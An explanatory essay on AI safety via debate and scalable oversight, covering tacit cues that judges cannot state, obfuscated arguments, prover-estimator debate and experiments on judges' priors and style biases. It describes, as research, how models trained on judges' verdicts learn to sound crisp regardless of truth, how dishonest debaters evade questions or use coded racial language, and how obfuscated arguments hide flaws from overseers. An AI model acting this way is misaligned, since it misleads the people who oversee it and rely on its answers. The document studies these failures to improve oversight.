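Most readers still can't recognise AI text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people rated AI-written and human-written news almost identically when asked about the source. They improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, got worse after about 30, and increasingly defaulted to calling everything fake. Raters who judge long batches of AI answers might tire in the same way.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such experiments. In one, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell an AI system's mental health advice from an expert's. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. Clinicians learn from their work whether advice helps patients, but not how to tell whether an AI wrote it.

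People can judge speech more accurately than AI models. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

The newest AI models are excellent at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and misclassified one human author in 9,687. This matched the performance of Pangram, a commercial detector, and the models could also explain their verdicts. So current AI writing still contains reliable cues, even if most people can't use them.

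The models' explanations are not always their real reasons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before AI systems could have written it. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, Opus 5.5 and two other leading models changed no more verdicts than they did when the same test was run twice. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed 30 verdicts about who had come up with a text's ideas, so the dates did affect its judgements. Having to explain a verdict also made some models more accurate in these experiments, unlike the students who rated jams less well after giving reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol gained more than 10 percentage points at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose.

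### Sounding like an expert

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, states that non-experts can judge how trustworthy human experts are by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert fields.

There is some reason to believe this about people. Someone who doesn't understand boilers will usually struggle to describe a fault precisely, and may contradict themselves if they try. Confidence is a worse signal than crispness, because overconfident people state their opinions more assertively, and Kahneman and Klein warn that others then believe them more than they should.

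An experiment on literary writing suggests that laypeople and experts can judge the same writing quite differently. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had graduates of leading writing programmes and AI models imitate famous authors in short excerpts. The graduates also judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, but never their own. They strongly preferred the human excerpts, both as imitations and for the quality of the writing. College-educated readers without that training preferred the quality of the AI excerpts and saw no difference in how well the two kinds of excerpt imitated the author. These readers also hardly agreed with each other, so their judgements would have been little help in identifying which writers had the training.

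Judging AI systems by crispness has a further problem, because a language model can produce a precise false sentence as easily as a precise true one, without the hesitation a person would show. AISI suggests looking for signals with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings instead of its words. Researchers could also check how often a model's crisp answers are correct compared with its vague ones, though they would need to repeat the test after each round of training.

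### How training can ruin a good cue

Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers are crisp, but only 20% of its wrong ones are. Crispness then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a judge who starts with even odds that an answer is correct should be 80% confident in it if it is crisp.

Now suppose developers train the model on this judge's verdicts. A crisp wrong answer earns the same reward as a crisp correct one, so the model learns to be crisp whether or not it is right. Once 80% of its wrong answers are crisp too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a crisp answer should leave the judge's confidence at 50%. The judge can't tell from the answers that this has happened, so the judge keeps relying on experience that was sound before the training and is 80% confident in answers that are right half the time.

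Jakesch and colleagues demonstrated a mild version of this. They trained programs to predict whether people would think a human wrote a text. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but the researchers used them to produce AI-written profiles that people would probably think were written by humans. New participants thought humans wrote 65.7% of these profiles, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans did write. Training with a reward model could exploit the judges' habits much further because it changes the system itself.

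A cue can also disappear when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each author it had to imitate, at a cost of about $81 per author. The readers with writing degrees, who had strongly preferred the human excerpts, now preferred the AI's. Pangram had flagged 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of the new ones, which had lost features such as the clichés. The readers may well have been right that the new excerpts were better, but anyone who had learned to recognise AI writing by its clichés would have had to learn new cues.

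Some cues should stay reliable longer than others. *StoryScope* (2026) found that newer models often lose the surface habits of AI prose, but their stories can still be identified by their structure. AI stories tend to state their themes openly, resolve every chain of cause and effect, and tell events in order. Changing these traits requires rewriting the story, not just replacing words. Similarly, it is easier for a debater to learn to sound precise than to learn to give figures that hold up when checked.

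A formula fitted to an expert's judgements goes out of date just as the expert does, and Kahneman and Klein recommend formulas only where conditions are unlikely to change. Developers who rely on unexplained verdicts therefore have to retest their judges for each new model, using answers from that model that they already know to be right or wrong. Preferably, the model should have produced those answers after learning from the same judges.

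The judge of the letter is safer, as long as the forger has only one attempt. A forger who could send a thousand drafts and learn whether each one sounded wrong could get one past the judge without knowing what the judge was listening for.

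## The argument that debate fails on unexplained judgements, premise by premise

Suppose the judge's ear is reliable, and the letter sounds wrong because someone really did forge it. Debate may still be unable to use this skill. The argument for thinking so has four steps:

1. Debate settles a question by reducing it to leaf questions that the judge can answer directly.
2. Some verdicts rest on cues that nobody can put into words.
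3. For such a verdict, the leaf question must be either the original question again or a substitute built from the reasons people can state.
4. Training then rewards whatever wins on the substitute.

If this is right, the debate about the letter can end in two ways. The judge may still have to decide whether the letter sounds wrong, in which case the debate hasn't helped. Or Alice and Bob may end up arguing about whether the author would write "cordially", and the AI systems will learn to win arguments about that word.

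### How far a debate narrows the question

Narrowing a dispute works well when the debaters can put every step into words. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the dispute moves to a single call to a software library, then to the library's documentation, and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

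Not every debate narrows like this. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, the judge read the whole exchange and picked a winner. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI began with free exchanges of this kind in 2019, using people as debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. So the team made the debaters choose one disputed claim at a time, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim.

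So debate doesn't have to reduce a question to small leaf questions. Developers could leave the question about the letter whole, but that would allow the evasions that narrowing was meant to prevent.

### Answering a leaf by looking

The theorems about debate let a judge answer a leaf question without giving a reason, just as people can recognise a bus in a picture. Alice and Bob can agree about the postmark and the family news, and leave the judge to decide only whether the prose sounds like the author. That is one part of the original question, not the whole question again or a substitute for it. The debaters can also argue about how much to trust the judge's answer, for example by asking whether the judge had heard a rumour of forgery.

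But if the debaters narrow the question further, they may remove what the judge needs to recognise anything. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a game in which two players see a photograph of a dog or a cat and argue about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw, plus one pixel that each player may reveal at the end. In one game, the honest player pointed out a dog's long, floppy ear, and the opponent claimed that part of it was a cat's pointed ear. The honest player answered that the cat's head would then have to be where the photograph showed only bricks. When the opponent said the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks, the honest player replied that there was no edge there, and the opponent gave up.

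The honest player won most of these informal games, though nobody can recognise a dog from one pixel. The players could explain how a patch of colour was evidence for the shape of an ear, and how the ear was evidence for the animal. With the letter, nobody can explain how a particular phrase contributes to the whole sounding wrong, and a judge who sees only that phrase may find it normal.

### What people lose when they see only a piece

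Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, disagreed about how much this loss matters. They were discussing iterated amplification, which also splits tasks into pieces. Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small for safety. A clever enough message might persuade a person to stop cooperating with the people they were supposed to help, and he hoped very simple questions would leave no room for such a message.

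In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano conceded that people cannot break some of their abilities into parts. In an example he credited to Dai, someone who has seen many English phrases with their French translations may have learned to translate but can access this knowledge only by translating something. Christiano proposed breaking up such tasks anyway. No translator would see a whole sentence, so the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" but thought it might be acceptable if large groups of such overseers could still learn what they needed from outside sources, including human experts.

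Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, replied that the overseers would lose more than their knowledge of French. He compared a translator's knowledge to the connections deep inside a neural network, which can be used only with the kind of input the network learned from. For a translator, that input is a sentence in its context. People may likewise need to see a whole request to understand what it means and what would help the person who made it. An overseer who saw only fragments would take them too literally and miss second meanings. Dai thought outside experts would not solve the problem, because they couldn't pass on everything they knew by answering small questions, and large questions might corrupt their judgement.

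Christiano thought that people could still translate well by listing the possible meanings of each phrase, looking up how others had used it and working out which meanings fitted together. Dai objected that this requires explicit knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder for an AI system to learn than translation. They disagree about whether a long enough explicit procedure can replace a skill. Even if it can, the procedure doesn't use the translator's skill, so it wouldn't help in a debate that depends on one particular judge's sense of what sounds right.

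Some experimental evidence suggests that small pieces of an argument are hard to judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

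Debate can avoid some of this loss because its leaf questions can come with context. Under the OpenAI team's rules, the judge focused on the last round but could read the earlier ones to understand it. A judge could reread the whole letter before answering a question about one paragraph. This takes more of the judge's time and gives the debaters more chances to influence the judge, but developers can accept these drawbacks.

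### Cues that should not count

Some cues affect a verdict only while nobody mentions them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name alone changed an applicant's chance of hearing back. Irving and Askell suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a debate might help. An employer who only has to decide whether to call an applicant may not notice the name's influence. In a debate, someone would have to argue that the name counts against the applicant, which would sound obviously racist and might turn at least some judges against discriminating.

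If so, it is good that debate loses this cue, because we can know that an applicant's name should not matter without knowing who deserved the job. But Irving and Askell only proposed this experiment. They noted that it would differ from the original study because the employers in that study did not know they were taking part.

A debater can also exploit the cue without stating it. Irving and Askell warned elsewhere in the article that an AI system might learn to make arguments in coded racial language. It could say that an applicant "wouldn't fit in" and let the name influence the judge. The opponent could ask for another judge to read the same résumé under a different name, but only if it suspected the name was the problem.

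A cue that sounds bad may still deserve weight. "This person can't spell" may sound snobbish, but it is a fair reason to doubt that a retired schoolteacher wrote the letter. An employer should ignore a name on a résumé even if it predicts something, but someone judging who wrote the letter has no reason to ignore spelling. The résumé example therefore shows only that some tacit cues deserve no weight. The argument against debate still applies to cues that are both informative and legitimate.

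Someone can often put even those cues into words. Researchers eventually identified what the intensive care nurses were noticing, and an AI debater with all the author's letters might discover what the judge notices. But the judge would still have to know how much weight to give each cue.

### Forty weak cues

Suppose Bob can name everything that makes the letter sound wrong. He has found 40 cues, such as a slightly long opening sentence and an extra comma, and each is 1.1 times as likely to appear in a forgery as in a genuine letter. The cues are independent, so in either kind of letter, the presence of one doesn't make another more or less likely. Before anyone reads the letter, the odds that it is forged are 1 to 20. After the judge has taken k cues into account:

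odds of forgery = (1 ÷ 20) × 1.1ᵏ

| Cues taken into account | Odds of forgery | Probability of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.055 to 1 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.13 to 1 | 11.5% |
| 31 | 0.96 to 1 | 49% |
| 39 | 2.06 to 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 2.26 to 1 | 69% |

If the debate narrows to one cue and Bob proves his point, the probability rises from 4.8% to 5.2% and Alice still wins. If the judge starts from all 40 cues and Alice refutes one, the probability falls from 69% to 67% and Bob still wins. She would have to refute nine to change the verdict. The answer to any single question barely changes the probability here, whereas the last question in the debate about counting primes decided the whole debate.

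Bob could instead list all 40 cues and multiply their likelihood ratios. Alice would then claim that the extra comma is no more common in forgeries than in genuine letters, so its ratio is 1 rather than 1.1. Suppose the comma actually appears in 22% of forgeries and 20% of genuine letters. By the usual statistical standards, the judge would need about 6,500 letters of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and no one has that many forgeries of one person's letters.

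The judge's overall impression is much easier to test than any single cue. The 40 cues together have a likelihood ratio of about 45. To a judge that accurate, 90% of forgeries and 2% of genuine letters might sound wrong, and a test on a hundred letters of each kind would be plenty to show the difference. For evidence like this, people can check the whole more easily than the parts, which is the opposite of what debate relies on.

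Barnes and Christiano had a similar difficulty with physics problems. They drew parts of the honest arguments as trees, with each claim resting on smaller claims below it. For the smallest claims, the largest disagreement between the debaters was a probability of about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

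The judge had to be so confident because their scoring rule penalised debaters heavily for being very sure of something false. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. The honest debater gains slightly if the claim is true but loses a great deal if it is false. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the two debaters' expected scores are equal when the judge is about 98.9% confident in the claim.

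Such small differences matter because they add up. The partial trees contained around 30 claims, with less than half of each tree filled in. If 60 independent claims are each 99.9% likely, there is a 94% chance that all of them are true. If each is 96% likely, the chance is only 9%. The letter involves an even finer distinction, since a likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves someone from 50% to 52.4%. But Bob can be wrong about several cues and still be right about the letter, whereas one false claim can ruin the physics argument.

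The cues may also be correlated. An author with a fever might write longer sentences, use more commas and forget to ask after the judge's garden in the same letter. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applies a standard formula, in which n pieces of evidence with an average correlation of r are worth as much as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.08, Bob's 40 cues are worth about ten, which lowers the probability of forgery from 69% to about 11.5%. More cues would hardly help him, because at that correlation no number of cues is worth more than 12.5 independent ones.

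This gives Alice something to argue about. If she can show that the author was ill that week, she doesn't need to know what the judge hears. That one checkable fact might explain most of the strangeness at once. Debate is therefore of some use for the letter, even though it is badly suited to weighing the cues one by one.

### What training rewards

A judge who can't weigh 40 cues may answer an easier question instead, such as whether the letter contains a phrase the author never used before. Bob will learn to find such a phrase in almost any letter, because people constantly write new phrases. If the judge always accepts one as proof of forgery, Bob will win on genuine letters too.

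Alice can object by producing letters that are certainly genuine but contain new phrases. Barnes and Christiano had a rule that allowed such objections. In each round, the debaters could argue about which answer to the main question their latest statements better supported. An honest debater who accepted every individual claim could still dispute what the claims implied. So training rewards success on the substitute only if the opponent can't show that it is a poor one.

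Alice can show that a new phrase proves little, but Bob can't supply stronger evidence because the cues are tacit. If the judge then sets the impression aside and goes by what the debaters have established, only the prior of 4.8% remains. A system trained on such verdicts would learn to call every letter genuine. It would never catch a forgery, but if the prior is accurate, it would classify 20 of every 21 letters correctly. This failure is less alarming than learning to mislead the judge, but an accuracy of 95% could easily hide it.

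The judge could also vote on how the letter sounds and ignore the stated reasons. Training would then reward whichever debater's side matches the judge's impression. The debaters can't rewrite the letter, but they can influence how the judge reads it. If Bob keeps mentioning how stiff the prose is, it may start to sound stiff to the judge.

### When the debater cannot explain

An AI debater may also know more than it can put into an argument. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano (2020) imagined a language model that has learned English and Klingon, an alien language from *Star Trek*, from separate collections of text. Nobody speaks both languages and no translations exist, but the model is fluent in each and in some sense knows what the Klingon words mean.

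Suppose Alice says that "qapla" means "great success" and Bob says it means "minor success". They could quote sentences that contain the word, but each would be weak evidence, so they would have to average over many. To interpret each sentence, they would also have to agree about its other words, which might be no easier than the original question. They might also be unable to find the right sentences, just as someone who speaks Spanish doesn't remember every text and conversation that taught them a word.

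A better-informed judge could help as long as the knowledge originally came from people. But Christiano expected AI systems to discover things for themselves, for example by writing programs and learning what works. A system might then say it has a feeling that a business plan will make a lot of money. Users could fall behind their competitors if they ignored such advice, but if they followed it, they could oversee the system only by waiting for the results.

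One reader suggested that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would then pick a random passage and decide which dictionary was more helpful for understanding it. This would test how useful the debaters' knowledge was, rather than the reasons they gave. Another participant replied that repeating this test throughout training would take a great deal of resources, and that dictionaries leave out most of what speakers know, so someone who relies on a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator.

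The OpenAI team left such knowledge out of its 2019 experiments because it wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding them, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team had tried a question about a slinky, a loose toy spring. Videos clearly showed what the slinky did, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation for it. Barnes and colleagues wrote that they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater could offer only empirical evidence.

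The exclusion made sense, because the team was looking for the easiest questions on which debate should work but didn't. But it also means that we can learn little about intuitive knowledge from the experiments. Judges could have answered the slinky question correctly by watching a video, without a debate. In the difficult cases, the debater's evidence is spread over millions of examples, so no video could show it.

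### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but whose factors nobody has published. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A standard test shows this without finding them, and the debater can prove that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that there is no such factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably picking out a false one would amount to being able to factor the number.

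This is an obfuscated argument, because neither debater can find the flaw. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. The two situations look alike to the judge. In each, one debater presents a long argument and says it is very unlikely to contain a mistake, and the other says a mistake is quite likely but can't point to it.

Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If one of a thousand steps is false, a judge who checks a hundred at random will miss it nine times out of ten.

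Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that the proof about the test is much easier to check than the claims about factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that it's correct. But they believed that for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could produce arguments a judge couldn't distinguish from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine many of them. A judge also couldn't reject arguments for differing from the debater's real reasoning, because honest arguments often differed from it too.

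An experienced physicist may sense that a mistake in a certain kind of argument would have shown up by now. The judge could use that information if the physicist could justify it. But Barnes and Christiano noted that the physicist's reason might be an intuition from having seen many examples, which a debate can't convey. The debater then can't explain their judgement, like the judge who says that the letter sounds wrong.

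### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and they repeat the process with it.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. The test in each round is whether his estimates for the smaller claims fit the figure he gave for the larger claim, except in the last round, where it is a person's judgement. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in a mistake gains more than she has lost.

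Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Whichever one Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's figure will be off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Since she can't tell where he is wrong, she gains very little by hiding a mistake from both of them.

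Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable Bob always exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, as long as each round has only a few subclaims. Their limit on the computing power he needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, so he couldn't take on 40 cues at once. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train him. It constructs his estimates by comparing them with the true answers, which developers don't have, so training would have to find equally good estimates without them.

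An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors corrected the definition in the 2026 revision.

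A proof with 40 steps has a ρ of 40, because one wrong step can ruin it. For the letter, nine of the 40 cues would have to prove worthless before the verdict changed, so ρ is 40 ÷ 9, or about 4.4. By this measure, the case for forgery is much more stable than the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might check mathematical claims by computer and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

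But the prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. A model that can only detect that the letter is odd, or can translate "qapla" but not explain the translation, can't provide the subclaims. Without a stable argument, it loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe outcome, since the method can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

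Barnes thought this left the original problem largely unsolved, though she praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, an account of the method by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She had always seen the difficulty as accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Developers could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The new method still has an advantage over doing that, because it gives a dishonest prover little to gain and an honest one a reason to look for stable arguments. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

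### Whether the judge can be wrong about a leaf

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person judging one small claim, and the proof treats that judgement as true. If the judge says that a paragraph sounds wrong, for example, the proof assumes that it does. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate generally define what is correct by human judgements.

This makes sense for some questions. When someone says which of two posters they like better, there may be no fact for them to get wrong. But whether a letter was forged doesn't depend on what the judge hears. Questions about values are harder to place. Irving and Askell suggested that the right answer might be the one a person would give after learning about their own biases, with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. By this standard, a quick verdict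 about what someone values can also be wrong.

If developers treat a fallible judge's verdict as the definition of a correct answer, even a perfect debate will reproduce the judge's mistakes. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the prover-estimator method, imagined judges who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. If Bob gives honest probabilities, he loses when the judge disagrees with him. If he predicts the judge's mistakes instead, he loses because his estimates contradict each other. Irving replied that debate is a quick way to evaluate a very large set of human judgements. If people are systematically biased, the result could be wrong even if someone worked through the whole set. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats such errors as a weak point of debate.

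Zhang and colleagues instead assume that people sometimes carry out a check incorrectly. In their method, a person questions a single AI system, and each check its claim passes counts as evidence for the claim. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail because of the person's mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and a claim must pass ten, the method can guarantee only about a 60% chance of accepting a true claim, even when the AI system always responds well.

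To limit false acceptances, Zhang and colleagues need to know how often a check could let a false claim through, whatever the AI system does. They can sometimes work this out from the task. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and violates at least one, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a violation. This can't be calculated for a judgement that a letter sounds wrong, so developers would have to measure how often the judge accepts forgeries. But the judge's error rate on a hundred old letters may be far lower than on letters that an AI system chooses because it expects the judge to get them wrong.

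## Experiments on judges' priors and sensitivity to style

If experimenters use questions they know the answers to, they can measure how often a debate's judge is wrong. In early experiments, they tried to keep judges' own opinions from influencing their decisions. More recently, they have included judges who started with false beliefs, or have changed how one side's arguments sounded.

### Judges with no opinion to start with

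In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates at New York University about science fiction stories. The debaters, many from the university's debating team, had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges chose the correct answer out of two in 84% of 154 debates. When they instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were correct in 74% of 96 sessions.

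The judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer beforehand, because the answers depended on the plots of stories they hadn't read. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This made it easier to see whether the arguments had informed them, but left open how debate would work with judges who have strong opinions.

In two experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues let judges skim the story for 90 seconds, and debates did not make their answers significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that these judges may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters, and so given the debaters little attention. But the 2022 debates also stopped after one or two turns, which gave the debaters less chance to expose a lie.

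The New York team looked for the causes of each of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition held by the judge. Style seemed to matter less. Judges gave too much weight to the honest debater's superficial behaviour in 13% of these debates and were swayed by rhetoric in 8%. However, those percentages represent only about three and two debates, and the researchers could count only the influences they noticed.

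### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after a debate. They deliberately included people who were wrong at the start, and analysed the verdicts of 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments across several versions of the experiment. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a narrower question, such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, they answered again.

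| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – those with a true general belief (47) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – those with a false general belief (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Most of the improvement came from people with a false general belief. Of the judges who first got the narrower question wrong, 35% switched to the right answer, while 11% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it. Debate therefore did more than make people unsure and guess again.

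The final accuracy after a debate is less impressive than the gain. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% accuracy of people who questioned an adviser. The adviser group had also started ten points higher, so they had fewer errors to correct. Questioning the adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 without making people more accurate. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

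Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions. For example, someone who read about American policy in the 1970s might then answer a question about an accident involving a supersonic aircraft in 2000. But the 58.4% in the last row was not significantly better than chance. The researchers point out that it is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. But the groups were so small that the true difference could be more than ten points either way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

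These judges also held their beliefs weakly, because Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know much about. If we treat a confidence of 58 as a probability, a judge with the wrong answer starts with odds of about 1.4 to 1 against the truth. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favour of the truth would bring that judge to even odds, while a judge who is 95% confident of something false would need a ratio of 19.

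Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about more familiar subjects, COVID-19 and climate change, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Some of their judges held mainstream views and others were more sceptical. Debate helped here too, although according to Carro and colleagues the human judges gained less than those in Carro's experiment. This doesn't prove that stronger beliefs are harder to correct, because the people in Rahman's study started with more correct answers. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. Models that played the part of a particular person did better than both the human judges and the models without such a role.

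In both studies, the debaters could often point to facts. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, the dishonest side argued that the United States could not have restricted supersonic passenger flights because no such aircraft worked reliably. The honest side replied that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. A judge with a false belief can learn from that reply and explain why they changed their mind. The judge of the letter may have heard a rumour of forgery, but Alice has no comparable fact to counter an impression that the letter sounds wrong.

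### Panels of judges

Developers could ask several people to judge the same debate. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

Voting cancels errors that differ from person to person. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 61% of the time. But voting usually won't correct a false belief that most of the judges share. In groups where at least two of the three judges started with a false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

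Discussing the debate changed accuracy little. Other participants talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The accuracy of people who discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Panels made up only of AI models showed why discussion can fail. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, to start with either a true or a false belief. In panels of three, copies in the minority changed their answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. Outnumbered copies gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. When the copies had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion helped panels of seven judges that combined different models and different invented backgrounds,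 raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement.

### Judges who know what the AI system thinks

A judge may also have a prior about the AI system itself. Someone whose job is to check a model that is usually right will expect its next answer to be right too.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers.

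Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a single-round debate. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent up to about 20 minutes researching it online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing opinion. The questions themselves may also have been misleading, since ten people who researched them without AI averaged about the same accuracy, 73%. But those ten people's scores varied much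 more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored below 60%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards its accuracy of 75%, though ten people are too few to be sure.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This suggested that untrained people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it. But Recchia and colleagues found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who did not. They suspect that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

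That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so it will help less as models improve. The strategy also doesn't explain why people beat the model on reading comprehension in the same experiment. Neither of these studies tested a full debate, and in the published version Recchia and colleagues (2026) add that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". The reanalysis shows why experimenters should ask judges for a verdict before and after the debate. Otherwise, the correct verdict of a judge who already knew about Concorde would be credited to the debate.

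### Changing how an argument sounds

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how style affects judges. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had AI debaters accuse two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. They then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They applied each type of rewrite equally often to the right and wrong sides. The facts of the story stayed the same, although one type of rewrite added a supporting reason. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose the culprit.

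The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when its speeches had been altered, and 49.7% when the other side's had. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the altered side, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. Estimates for the four types of alteration ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each was based on only about 75 people and none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the alterations had an effect overall, but not which types worked.

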